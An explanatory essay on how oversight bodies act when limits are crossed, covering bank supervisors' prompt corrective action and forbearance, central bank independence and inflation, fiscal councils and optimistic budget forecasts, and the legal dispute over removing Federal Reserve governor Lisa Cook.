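US regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. For other trials, the FDA offers recommendations. Its current guidance is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). A 2024 draft would update this guidance for committees that oversee a drug's whole development programme and for trials that change their design in response to interim results. The draft is marked on the agency's website as neither final nor in effect, and no final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list that runs to October 20, 2026.

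The National Institutes of Health, which funds many of the trials without company sponsors, is also revising its data and safety monitoring policy and has asked for public comments, according to the CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*.

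## Do bank supervisors act when a bank crosses the line?

Unlike the committee in a drug trial, which can only advise the sponsor, a bank supervisor can close a bank against its owners' wishes, and the owners cannot dismiss the supervisor. Even so, the US Congress concluded in 1991 that supervisors had kept failing banks open too long, and it passed a law that set out what they must do at each stage of a bank's decline.

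### A rule to bind the supervisors

Delay is expensive because the government insures bank deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to leave a failing bank, so it can stay open and keep lending after it becomes insolvent. Its owners then have almost nothing left to lose and may make risky loans, which economists call gambling for resurrection. The owners keep the bank if the loans pay off, and the insurance fund bears the loss if they fail.

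In the 1980s American supervisors let many insolvent savings and loan associations, or thrifts, gamble this way. Pike and Thomson (1992), in *FDICIA's Prompt Corrective Action Provisions*, cite an estimate that late intervention added $66 billion, in 1990 dollars, to the cost of the decade's thrift failures and those still expected. Another study found that failing to act against thrifts that were already short of capital at the end of 1979 more than tripled the direct cost of dealing with them. The economist Edward Kane argued that supervisors served a political clientele as well as taxpayers and had interests of their own, so they could gain by waiting even if they were independent of the banks.

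The 1991 law introduced prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five bands by their capital. Capital is the value of a bank's assets, as recorded in its accounts, minus its debts. Regulators use several capital ratios, and a bank's worst ratio determines its band. The table shows the simplest ratio, capital as a share of total assets.

| Band | Capital ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
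| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No corrective action |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | No recovery plan |
| Undercapitalized | 3% to 4% | The bank submits a recovery plan within 45 days, limits its growth and needs permission to expand |
| Significantly undercapitalized | 2% to 3% | The bank must, if possible, raise capital or merge, and must limit the interest it pays on deposits |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | The supervisor puts the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

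The last band uses a slightly different measure of capital, tangible equity. In that band, the supervisor and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, can agree on an alternative to closure. Supervisors kept the power to set most of the limits.

The bands cover only banks already in serious decline. Based on March 1992 figures, the proposed limits would have put 291 commercial banks in the bottom three bands, while the FDIC's own list of problem banks had 981 names, more than three times as many.

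A trigger can do good without firing. *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* (Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues, 2017) concludes from FDIC data for 1996 to 2014 that many banks had strong incentives to stay in the top bands, especially during the financial crisis of 2008 to 2010. But a strong incentive to stay above a line also gives a bank a reason to report that it is above the line when it is not.

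### The bank values its own loans

Suppose a bank has $1,000 million in assets and $45 million in capital, a capital-to-assets ratio of 4.5%. Its assets include $100 million of loans to property developers who have stopped building. The bank makes the first estimate of how much they will repay, which is a matter of judgment. Every dollar it expects to lose reduces both its assets and its capital.

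| Share of the loans the bank expects to recover | Capital | Ratio | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $45 million | 4.5% | Adequately capitalized |
| 90% | $35 million | 3.5% | Undercapitalized |
| 80% | $25 million | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| 70% | $15 million | 1.5% | Critically undercapitalized |

A change of opinion about a tenth of the bank's assets is enough to move the bank from the second band to the last. Now suppose that 70% is the right figure, but the managers extend the loans, lend the developers the money to pay the interest, and keep reporting 4.5%. The 90-day deadline does not start. If the true loss grows to $50 million over the next year, the bank will owe $5 million more than it owns. If the supervisor had closed it at once, the bank would have owned $15 million more than it owed, before the costs of closing it.

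Examiners can challenge the bank's estimate, and they often do. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. Banks within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising their reported capital downward in the quarter after an examination, and hardly ever revised it upward. Capital at failing banks fell by about 9% of assets over their last five years, and about 4 of those 9 percentage points came from revisions to accounts already filed.

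Examiners must have prompted at least some of the revisions, because revisions were more common after federal examinations than after state ones, even at banks where the two alternated on a fixed schedule. Some banks might have made the same revisions anyway and just waited until the examination to record them. *Supervising Failing Banks* (revised July 2026) concludes that supervisors usually close banks based on hard capital figures, but that those figures are partly a result of supervision itself.

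Examiners evidently miss some losses. The FDIC loses an average of 23 cents for each dollar of assets on a failed bank's books. If supervisors closed banks just as their true capital fell to 2%, it should lose far less. Legal fees and sales to buyers who are short of money explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it.

### How prompt was the action in the financial crisis?

The law had its first serious test after 2007, when more than 300 banks failed at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. Loveland (2016), in *How prompt was regulatory corrective action during the financial crisis?*, used valuations from the sales of failed banks and an option pricing model to estimate what their loans had been worth before they closed. Banks that failed between 2008 and 2010 had consistently understated their loan losses, which let them report adequate capital when they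 were insolvent at market values. Supervisors had tolerated some of these banks for up to 18 months before seizing them, according to capital ratios corrected for the understated losses.

Buyers in a crisis may pay less for loans than the loans will eventually return, so part of the hidden loss could be a temporary fall in prices. The corrected ratios also can't show what the supervisors knew at the time. If they were misled by the accounts, their inaction over the 18 months was a failure to detect the problem rather than forbearance.

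*Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention* (Gallemore, 2022) measured how far each American commercial bank's provisions for bad loans lagged behind expected losses, then compared banks with similar reported finances. Between 2007 and 2009, supervisors were less likely to close banks that recognized losses late, or to take severe enforcement action against them. Further tests suggested that supervisors used the unclear accounts to avoid acting, since depositors and politicians put less pressure on a supervisor when they cannot see how weak a bank is. However, the banks chose their own accounting, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the pattern.

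Other evidence suggests that supervisors usually knew when a bank was in trouble. American examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), known as CAMELS after the six things it covers, such as capital, management and liquidity. According to Correia and colleagues, 70% of banks within a year of failure had the worst rating and only 7% had one of the two best. Yet supervisors had taken formal prompt corrective action against only about 25% of the banks that failed, although more than 80% had faced public enforcement of some kind. Many of the failed banks met the legal definition of critically undercapitalized only just before they failed. A supervisor could therefore follow the law exactly and still act very late, because the reported capital ratio fell below the legal threshold so long after the bank got into trouble.

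The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the same period in *Bank Regulation* (2011). It found that every bank that fell into the bottom three bands and then failed caused the insurance fund a loss. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had never entered the bands. That is a poor result for a law meant to limit losses, though the comparison leaves out banks that entered the bands and recovered. Supervisors told GAO that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

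GAO was equally critical of how supervisors used their remaining discretion. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. Supervisors often took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or entered the bands. GAO recommended considering extra triggers based on earlier signs of trouble, such as the quality of a bank's loans. Earlier triggers would produce more false alarms, since many banks with bad loans survive.

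### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining healthy state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The timing of this rotation does not depend on a bank's health, so Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used it in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how the two supervisors apply identical rules. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered banks with assets under $10 billion from 1996 through 2010.

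Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The difference was largest for the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgment. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits.

Neither state nor federal examiners work for the bank, so formal independence cannot explain the difference between them. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where the local economy was weak, and that unemployment was the most important factor. Closing a bank hurts local borrowers and employees, and a state official has more reason to care about them than an official in Washington does. States with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient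 with banks because they hoped to work there later.

The evidence suggests that the federal examiners' tougher ratings were also more accurate. A bank was more likely to fail later if its state examiners had rated it much more leniently than its federal examiners had. States with a wider gap between state and federal ratings also had more bank failures, and costlier ones. These comparisons between states are less convincing than the evidence from the rotation, because a state with a weak economy would probably have both lenient examiners and more failures.

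Correia and colleagues used the rotation to study the effects of strict supervision in a crisis. If a state examiner made the last visit before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, a federal examiner was likely to make the next one. Banks due for a federal visit were similar beforehand to those due for a state visit. Once a federal examiner marked a bank as troubled, overstretched supervisors kept watching it for the rest of the crisis.

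| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing in the crisis | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time until closure, for banks that failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the insurance fund, as a share of assets | 9 percentage points lower | 22% |
| Growth in lending, mid-2008 to the end of 2013 | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |

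This is unusually direct evidence that who decides affects both what is decided and when. But the estimates of time and cost savings come from only 116 failed banks. The time saved could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 800 days, and the plausible range for the cost saving just includes zero. The results apply to small state-chartered banks, because the largest banks are not eligible for the rotation.

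The first row could mean either that lenient supervisors kept banks open that should have closed, or that strict supervisors closed some banks that could have recovered. The lower cost per failure fits both explanations, since banks that could have recovered would also cost less to close.

Agarwal and colleagues also report evidence that two deciders are not always better than one. Before the rotation, state and federal supervisors both examined a bank in every period. When they began to alternate, supervision became more lenient because the stricter examiner was absent half of the time.

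### Mayors, savings banks and the European Central Bank

In Germany, each public savings bank serves a city or county, whose political leader chairs the bank's supervisory board. If the bank runs short of capital, this politician can use local taxpayers' money to save it or leave the rescue to the regional savings bank association and its safety fund.

Behn, Haselmann and colleagues, in *The political economy of bank bailouts*, found that politicians were about 30% less likely to step in during the year before an election. In a later version, *The Political Economy of Decentralization*, Bian, Haselmann and colleagues (2020) identified 148 cases between 1995 and 2010 in which a savings bank needed outside capital to meet the legal minimum. These cases were spread evenly across the election cycle. The election date therefore affected who rescued a bank but apparently not how weak the bank was,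 so rescues by politicians can be compared fairly with other rescues.

The associations were harsher, shrinking the bank or merging it with a neighbour. Over the next five years, its bad-loan ratio improved by 2.9 percentage points more than after a politician's rescue, and its capital ratio by 1.2 points more. Banks that politicians rescued lent more to inefficient firms and to firms with connections. Incomes and employment also grew more slowly in counties where the bank got into trouble after an election, when politicians were more likely to rescue it. This is evidence against the defence that mayors accept a weaker bank for the sake of the local economy. But banks rescued by the associations lost market share and cut off more of their existing borrowers.

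The associations are not neutral experts, since county politicians also take turns running them. Moving the decision to politicians who did not control that particular bank seems to have been enough to change the result. The German cases are weaker evidence about who decides that a trigger has fired, because in all of them the bank had already fallen short of its required capital and the politicians influenced what was done about it.

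In 2014, the European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities, which moved it much further from local interests. In 2020, Altavilla and colleagues used loan registers from several countries to examine the effect on lending. According to Correia and colleagues' summary, European Central Bank supervision reduced lending to high-risk firms and increased it to firms that were paying their debts on time. This result is consistent with the new supervisor being less willing to let banks prop up failing customers, but it does not show whether the European Central Bank declares a capital shortfall sooner than a national authority would. The comparison is also less reliable than the one from the American rotation, because the banks that changed supervisor were mostly the largest.

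### The case for waiting

Supervisors sometimes wait for good economic reasons rather than to protect themselves. In a panic, the market value of a bank's loans may fall well below what borrowers will eventually repay, so a bank that looks insolvent may prove sound months later. Closing it would destroy its relationships with local firms when other banks are not looking for new customers. If many supervisors act strictly at once, they can deepen the recession that is damaging the banks.

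The American rotation supports part of this argument. Stricter supervision reduced lending in every category, including business loans, which had lower default rates in the crisis. The banks also closed branches and cut staff. Correia and colleagues accept that some temporary forbearance can be the best policy in a crisis. They did not calculate whether the savings to the insurance fund outweighed the lost credit.

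The claim that panics destroy sound banks has less support. *Failing Banks* (2026), by the same three economists, follows most American commercial banks from 1863 through 2024 and finds that failures were highly predictable from simple figures in published accounts. *Bank Failures* (2026), their review of the evidence, concludes that banks that failed almost always had poor finances, whether or not depositors ran. Strong banks that suffered runs usually survived, sometimes because other banks helped or because they temporarily stopped paying out cash. If so, a supervisor who waits during a panic will more often keep a weak bank open than save a strong one.

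Supervisors can also delay closing a bank while openly admitting that it has crossed the line. The 1991 law allows the supervisor and the FDIC to choose an alternative to closure after a bank becomes critically undercapitalized. They can explain why the bank should stay open, with limits on dividends and risky loans in the meantime. If supervisors accept inflated loan values instead, the bank avoids those limits too. The objection is that an open admission could start a run, which is also a problem for auditors considering a warning about a bank.

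### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023 without facing prompt corrective action, because neither had reported capital low enough to require it. Silicon Valley Bank had disclosed a $15 billion loss on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, but accounting rules let it leave that loss out of its capital. Its reported capital was between 7% and 8% of its roughly $210 billion in assets. Subtracting the loss would have left about 0.5%, well within the lowest capital band.

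That calculation understates the bank's value, since its low-interest deposits were worth something for as long as the depositors stayed. But it shows how much a capital trigger depends on the accounting rule behind it, even when everyone reports honestly. The bank's CAMELS rating at the time was 2, or "satisfactory".

According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Federal Reserve and the FDIC identified numerous problems at the two banks as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action that would have forced the banks to fix them. GAO puts the net loss to the insurance fund at $3.2 billion. Officials at both agencies have said publicly that they did not do enough to make the banks respond.

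GAO used documents on 60 banks and interviews with 109 examiners to study how an examiner's concern becomes an enforceable order. It found that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for governance and risk management, which may have delayed stronger action against Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve had also never finished a rule on early intervention that Congress wanted in force by January 2012.

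A supervisory agency can be independent of the banks while the examiners who know a bank best have little influence on its findings. FDIC examiners assigned to two banks complained that managers changed their conclusions without consulting them or did not welcome disagreement. The FDIC did not require a formal meeting to hear the examination team before managers made such changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, recorded disagreements between examiners and their superiors, and GAO found that the OCC generally followed its own procedures.

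GAO also wanted the FDIC to rotate the case managers who oversee large banks, as the other two agencies do, so that they would not grow too close to bank executives. The FDIC disagreed. A new case manager would need time to learn a complicated bank, as a new auditor does. GAO's sample was also too small and selective to show that long-serving managers are more lenient.

### A higher bar for criticism

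In March 2024 GAO suggested that Congress require early action on signs other than capital, such as interest rate risk or poor management. American supervisors have since moved towards intervening less over management and procedure. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule defining an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement actions. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also either have caused material financial harm or be likely, if it continues, to harm the bank materially or create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

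The rule, which took effect on November 2, also sets a uniform standard for the formal warnings that examiners issue before any enforcement. According to the OCC (2026), it gives material financial risks priority over faults in policies, processes and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026). Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, says the rule sets a higher standard for issuing formal criticism and leaves more of the responsibility for managing risk to the banks.

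The case for the change is reasonable. Supervisors had raised many concerns at Silicon Valley Bank, and a shorter list might have made the dangerous ones harder for the bank and its examiners to overlook. Large unrealized losses and a reliance on depositors who could withdraw their money in a day would presumably count as material financial risks under the new rule. But weak management often shows up before financial damage, so examiners who must first show that material harm is likely may have to wait for evidence that arrives late, as it did with capital.

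The Federal Reserve is also changing who makes these judgments. It plans to organize supervision into five regions, each under a single leader, and to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Putting one person in charge of a region could reduce the steps between an examiner's concern and a decision, but it would also make the outcome depend more on that person's willingness to hear bad news.

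## Do independent central banks and fiscal councils hold to limits better than governments do?

The Federal Reserve also sets American interest rates, and there it may have to resist the government rather than the banks. Cheap credit before an election wins votes, and the inflation it causes comes later. Governments face a similar temptation with budgets, because voters notice new spending sooner than new debt. Most rich democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates but leave budgets to politicians, which allows a rough comparison.

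The comparison is only rough because the limits differ. Many central banks aim for 2% inflation, and a statistics office publishes the figure every month, so it is hard to dispute whether inflation has passed the target. But no rule sets when interest rates must then rise, or by how much. In Britain, missing the target by more than one percentage point has a small automatic consequence, a letter from the governor of the Bank of England to the finance minister explaining why.

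A deficit limit is closer to a true trigger. European Union rules cap a government's deficit at 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), and a government that exceeds the cap can be told to reduce its deficit by a deadline. However, the member states' finance ministers decide whether to take each step of this procedure. In November 2003 they put it on hold for France and Germany, although both were over the limit.

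### Scoring a central bank

In theory, an independent central bank can make a more believable promise of low inflation than a government can, because it doesn't need votes. If a government announces 2% inflation and unions and employers sign wage contracts on that basis, the government can then create some extra jobs by letting inflation rise to 5%. Unions foresee this and ask for wages that assume 5% inflation from the start, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

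To test the theory, economists use scores like Romelli's, which rate a central bank's legal independence from 0 to 1. In the older index that Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published in 1992, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.5 and a term of under four years 0. Other items cover who can dismiss the governor, who sets policy, what the bank's goals are and how much it may lend to the government.

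A central bank's independence score depends on which items an index includes and how it weights them. Eijffinger and de Haan found that the main indexes give some central banks strikingly different scores, although most of the indexes are based on Cukierman's. Adam Posen, then a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, argued in *When central banks buy bonds* that only two of the legal features predict inflation: whether the government can dismiss the governor without cause, and whether it can force the bank to buy government bonds. If he is right, much of a typical score does not help predict inflation.

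### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen rich countries, provides the best-known early evidence. Between 1955 and 1988, prices rose by about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and by about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Across all sixteen, the correlation between independence and average inflation is about −0.8, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment.

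A comparison of sixteen countries can't establish causation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* also objects that such samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. A country that ties its currency to another's gives up much of its control over inflation, however independent its central bank is by law.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, offered a more fundamental objection. Banks and other financial firms usually dislike inflation, and where they have political influence they may obtain both an independent central bank and low inflation. Posen measured this influence with a simple index:

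*financial opposition to inflation = universal banking + outside supervision + federalism − party fragmentation*

The first item is 1 if banks may combine at least two of lending, insurance and securities trading, which gives the financial sector a common interest. The second is 1 if an agency other than the central bank supervises the banks, which removes a source of conflict between the banks and the central bank. The third is 1 in federal states, where Posen expected national lobbies to have more influence. The fourth is the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties.

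In 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1989, a one-standard-deviation difference in this index was associated with inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen controlled for the index, legal independence had no significant effect on inflation.

This result could also mean that a strong financial lobby protects a central bank in practice, whatever the law says. Posen's index could then predict inflation better than the law does even if inflation is low because the bank is independent in practice. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that a government can get low inflation just by passing a statute than against the idea that independence in practice lowers inflation.

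Posen also observed that bringing inflation down seemed to cause at least as much unemployment under independent central banks as under others, and possibly more. If so, the people who lose their jobs when inflation is brought down have a legitimate complaint about officials they cannot vote out.

Later researchers have had more countries and reforms to study. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies in a 2010 meta-analysis. They found that journals favoured studies with the expected result, but that central bank independence still had an effect on inflation after correcting for this. In a separate analysis of more than 100 countries, they found a significant effect in only a minority, as Nagel (2026) notes in *Central bank independence*.

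*Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) examines 348 reforms that strengthened central bank independence and 95 that weakened it, in 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. Average inflation, on an adjusted scale, was 10.2% before a country's largest reform and 5.2% afterwards. That drop is weak evidence by itself that independence lowers inflation, because inflation fell in most of the world during the 1990s, when many of the reforms took place.

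Their statistical model is designed to separate the effects of the reforms from such trends, and it allows for inflation's tendency to persist from year to year. It estimates the long-run effect of moving from the least independent quarter of central banks to the most independent quarter.

| Group of countries | Estimated long-run change in annual inflation |
|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 3.7 percentage points lower |
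| Developing countries | 10.3 percentage points lower |

The larger effect in developing countries contradicts most earlier work. Nagel cites two other studies that split countries this way, one of which found an effect only in developing countries and the other only in advanced ones. So the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

The benefit also seems to arrive slowly. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque studied money supply growth after reforms in the same 155 countries in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*. Larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect, and reforms had less effect in countries that had reversed earlier ones. People apparently wait to see whether a government will respect the new law.

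### The slow response of 2021 and 2022

Independent central banks did poorly when inflation returned after the pandemic. The table shows how long three of them waited to raise interest rates after consumer price inflation passed 4%, twice their usual target.

| Central bank | Inflation first above 4% | First rate rise | Delay | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | April 2021 | March 2022 | 11 months | 9.1% |
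| European Central Bank | October 2021 | July 2022 | 9 months | 10.6% |
| Bank of England | October 2021 | December 2021 | 2 months | 11.1% |

No government had forced the central banks to wait. They thought that inflation came mainly from disrupted supplies and would soon fade, a mistake that many private forecasters shared. The Federal Reserve had also promised in September 2020 to keep rates near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation was on track to exceed 2% for some time. That promise, designed to address years of inflation below target, made the Fed slower to respond when inflation rose.

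The banks argue that much of the inflation was beyond their control, because higher interest rates do not produce more gas or computer chips. The table partly supports this, since the Bank of England raised rates first and still had the highest peak in inflation. Rate rises also take a year or more to have most of their effect, so acting a few months sooner would probably have lowered the peaks only somewhat.

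A second defence is that independence helped bring inflation down afterwards. DeLong (2024), in *A Few Lessons in Monetary Economics*, quotes an article by Posen arguing that an independent bank with a clear target keeps long-term inflation expectations steady, so it can respond flexibly and inflation will still return to target. By June 2024 inflation was down to 3% in the United States, 2.5% in the euro area and 2% in Britain, without a deep recession in any of them. This is a good argument for independence as protection against lasting inflation, but it doesn't excuse the delay. Brazil's central bank began raising rates in March 2021, only a month after gaining formal autonomy.

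### How an optimistic forecast hides a deficit

A government that controls its own budget forecast can avoid a deficit limit without falsifying anything. A country might have a GDP of €1,000 billion, a 3% deficit limit, and taxes that bring in 40% of GDP. Its government plans to spend €446 billion next year and 4% more each year after that. It forecasts that GDP, before adjusting for inflation, will also grow by 4% a year, but actual growth is 3%.

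In the first year the government expects GDP of €1,040 billion and revenue of €416 billion, which leaves a deficit of €30 billion, or 2.9% of GDP. GDP actually reaches €1,030 billion and revenue €412 billion, so the deficit is €34 billion, or 3.3% of GDP.

| Year | Forecast deficit | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% of GDP | 3.3% of GDP |
| 2 | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 4.1% |

A forecast that is one point too optimistic hides a small breach in the first year and a large one by the third. The statistics office can still report the breach later, but by then the government has spent the money and may have won an election.

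Jeffrey Frankel, an economist at Harvard, found in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) that official forecasts in 33 countries overestimated the budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was greater in booms, which governments tended to assume would last, and greater still in countries subject to the euro area's budget rules.

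*Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), by Frankel and Jesse Schreger, found that euro area governments made especially optimistic forecasts when their deficits were already above the 3% limit. They predicted rapid improvement, which made painful cuts look unnecessary, but the improvement systematically failed to occur. The limit seems to have changed their forecasts more than their budgets. Honest forecasters also make mistakes, and few foresaw the financial crisis of 2008, but bad luck cannot easily explain why the optimism was greatest among governments over the limit.

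The bias was smaller in euro countries where an independent institution supplied its own budget forecasts. Governments chose whether to create such an institution, so the difference probably overstates its effect.

### Chile's expert panels

Chile no longer lets its government set the two budget assumptions it would be most tempted to distort, the long-run price of copper and the economy's growth trend. Copper provides a large and unstable share of public revenue. Since 2001 the government has set its budget by a structural balance, an estimate of what the balance would be if copper sold at its long-run price and the economy were growing along its trend. When copper is expensive, the government must save most of the extra revenue, and when copper is cheap, it may borrow.

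A politician could get around this rule by declaring every high copper price permanent. The finance ministry therefore asks one panel of outside experts to estimate the average copper price over the next ten years and another to estimate the inputs to trend growth, such as investment and productivity. Each expert answers separately. The ministry discards the highest and lowest copper estimates and averages the rest, so a single compliant expert has little influence. The ministry chooses the experts, but it publishes their estimates.

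For the 2007 budget, the panel set a copper price of $1.21 a pound. Copper averaged about $3.20 that year, and Chile ran a surplus of roughly 8% of GDP, which left it with savings to spend in the 2009 recession. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts, unlike those of most countries, were not too optimistic, even in booms.

However, the panel badly underestimated the price of copper, which averaged about $3 over the ten years from 2007, two and a half times the estimate. Chile therefore saved far more than the rule would have required with a perfect forecast. The experts had no evident motive to mislead anyone, but their caution left the government with less to spend while students were protesting for better-funded schools.

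The panels also leave other assumptions to the government. In 2024 Chile's structural deficit exceeded 3% of GDP, against a target of about 2%, largely because the finance ministry had overestimated tax revenue.

### What fiscal councils can and cannot do

Most fiscal councils check a government's forecasts and comment on its budget but can't block it. Roel Beetsma and colleagues reported in 2019 that European countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and kept their fiscal rules more often. Selection is again a problem, because countries already inclined to keep their rules may be more likely to set up a council.

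Britain gives its fiscal council a larger role than most countries do. Since 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the official forecast and judged whether the government is likely to meet its own fiscal rules. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, can therefore no longer appear to meet the rules by assuming faster growth. But the OBR must base its forecast on the government's stated policy. From 2011 to 2025 chancellors repeatedly cancelled planned rises in fuel duty while keeping future rises in the plans, which made later deficits look smaller.

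The OBR has been too optimistic as well. For much of the 2010s it expected productivity growth to return to its old rate, and it repeatedly revised that forecast down. An independent forecaster has less reason to be optimistic than a finance minister, but it can make the same honest mistakes.

A government may also avoid asking for a forecast. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the office had offered one. Investors sold British government bonds, the Bank of England had to intervene to protect pension funds, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. The missing forecast was only one reason for the sell-off. In 2024 Parliament passed a law requiring the OBR to assess major tax and spending plans even if the chancellor does not ask it to.

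Councils without such support are easier to silence. After Hungary's new fiscal council criticised the budget in 2010, the government removed its funding and staff and replaced its members.

### Pressure on central banks

Central banks have stronger legal protection than most fiscal councils, and that protection has generally been growing. Since 2016, reforms have increased legal independence in 35 cases and reduced it in seven, according to a count cited by IMFS (2026), a monetary research institute in Frankfurt. Politicians can still influence a central bank by changing who runs it.

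Turkey is the clearest recent example. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who holds that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed central bank governors in July 2019, November 2020 and March 2021. The third, Naci Ağbal, had served for four months and had raised the main interest rate from 17% to 19% two days earlier. His successor cut it to 14% by the end of 2021, and the lira collapsed. Inflation reached 85% in October 2022, eight times the euro area's rate, a gap that the worldwide rise in energy prices cannot explain. After the 2023 election Erdoğan appointed new officials, who raised the interest rate to 50% by March 2024.

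Turkey is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect of replacing a governor. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, studied 132 changes of governor. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the appointment was politically motivated and the new governor also held unorthodox views.

Political pressure can influence a central bank even when no one is dismissed. Athanasopoulos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Drechsel, which found that personal contact between American presidents and the Federal Reserve chair can raise inflation strongly and persistently. Drechsel identified pressure partly from Richard Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates before the 1972 election.

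President Donald Trump has publicly pressured the Federal Reserve. Nagel, who heads Germany's central bank, describes research by two of its economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, on how markets reacted to Trump's posts and to press reports about the Federal Reserve from 2025. When pressure rose, interest rates on government bonds fell, as they would if investors expected looser policy. But share prices and the dollar also fell, and gold rose, while expected inflation did not rise. Investors seem to have worried more about American institutions in general than about inflation. These market reactions don't show that the Federal Reserve changed any decision.

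In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate although Trump wanted a cut. Its chair was Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed earlier that year (Rugaber 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). This is good evidence of independence in practice, though nobody knows whether the Fed would have raised the rate sooner without the pressure.

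### Who decides whether there is "cause"?

American law lets the president remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". This condition is a governance trigger, and the dispute over Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors, is largely about who decides whether it has been met. In August 2025 Trump became the first president to try to remove a governor when he announced Cook's removal. He cited allegations that she committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denies fraud, and her lawyers have described an "inadvertent error".

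Two lower courts let Cook stay in office while she challenged the decision, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four on June 29, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). The government had argued that the president's judgment of cause was "wholly unreviewable", which would have made the president the sole judge of a condition meant to restrain presidents. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026), the majority thought accepting the government's arguments would in effect turn the protection into "at-will employment".

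The Court held that judges can review a governor's removal, and that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing, before being removed. It did not fully define "cause". It rejected the government's definition, which covered any concern about a governor's conduct or competence, as too lenient, and Cook's narrower one as too strict. Whether misconduct counts as cause will depend partly on how serious it was and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The Court did not decide whether Cook's conduct qualifies.

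The dissenters had some reasonable objections. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the constitutional question was outside the case and saw a "serious tension" with *Trump v. Slaughter*, which had removed such protection from the Federal Trade Commission. The majority justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by citing the history of early American national banks, and few other agencies could cite a similar history.

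Trump responded to the ruling in October by creating a "committee of inquiry" to hear the allegations and recommend whether there is cause. Its members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, and two other officials Trump chose for their posts, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee provides the step the Court found missing, but its members depend on the person whose accusation they are judging. Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made.

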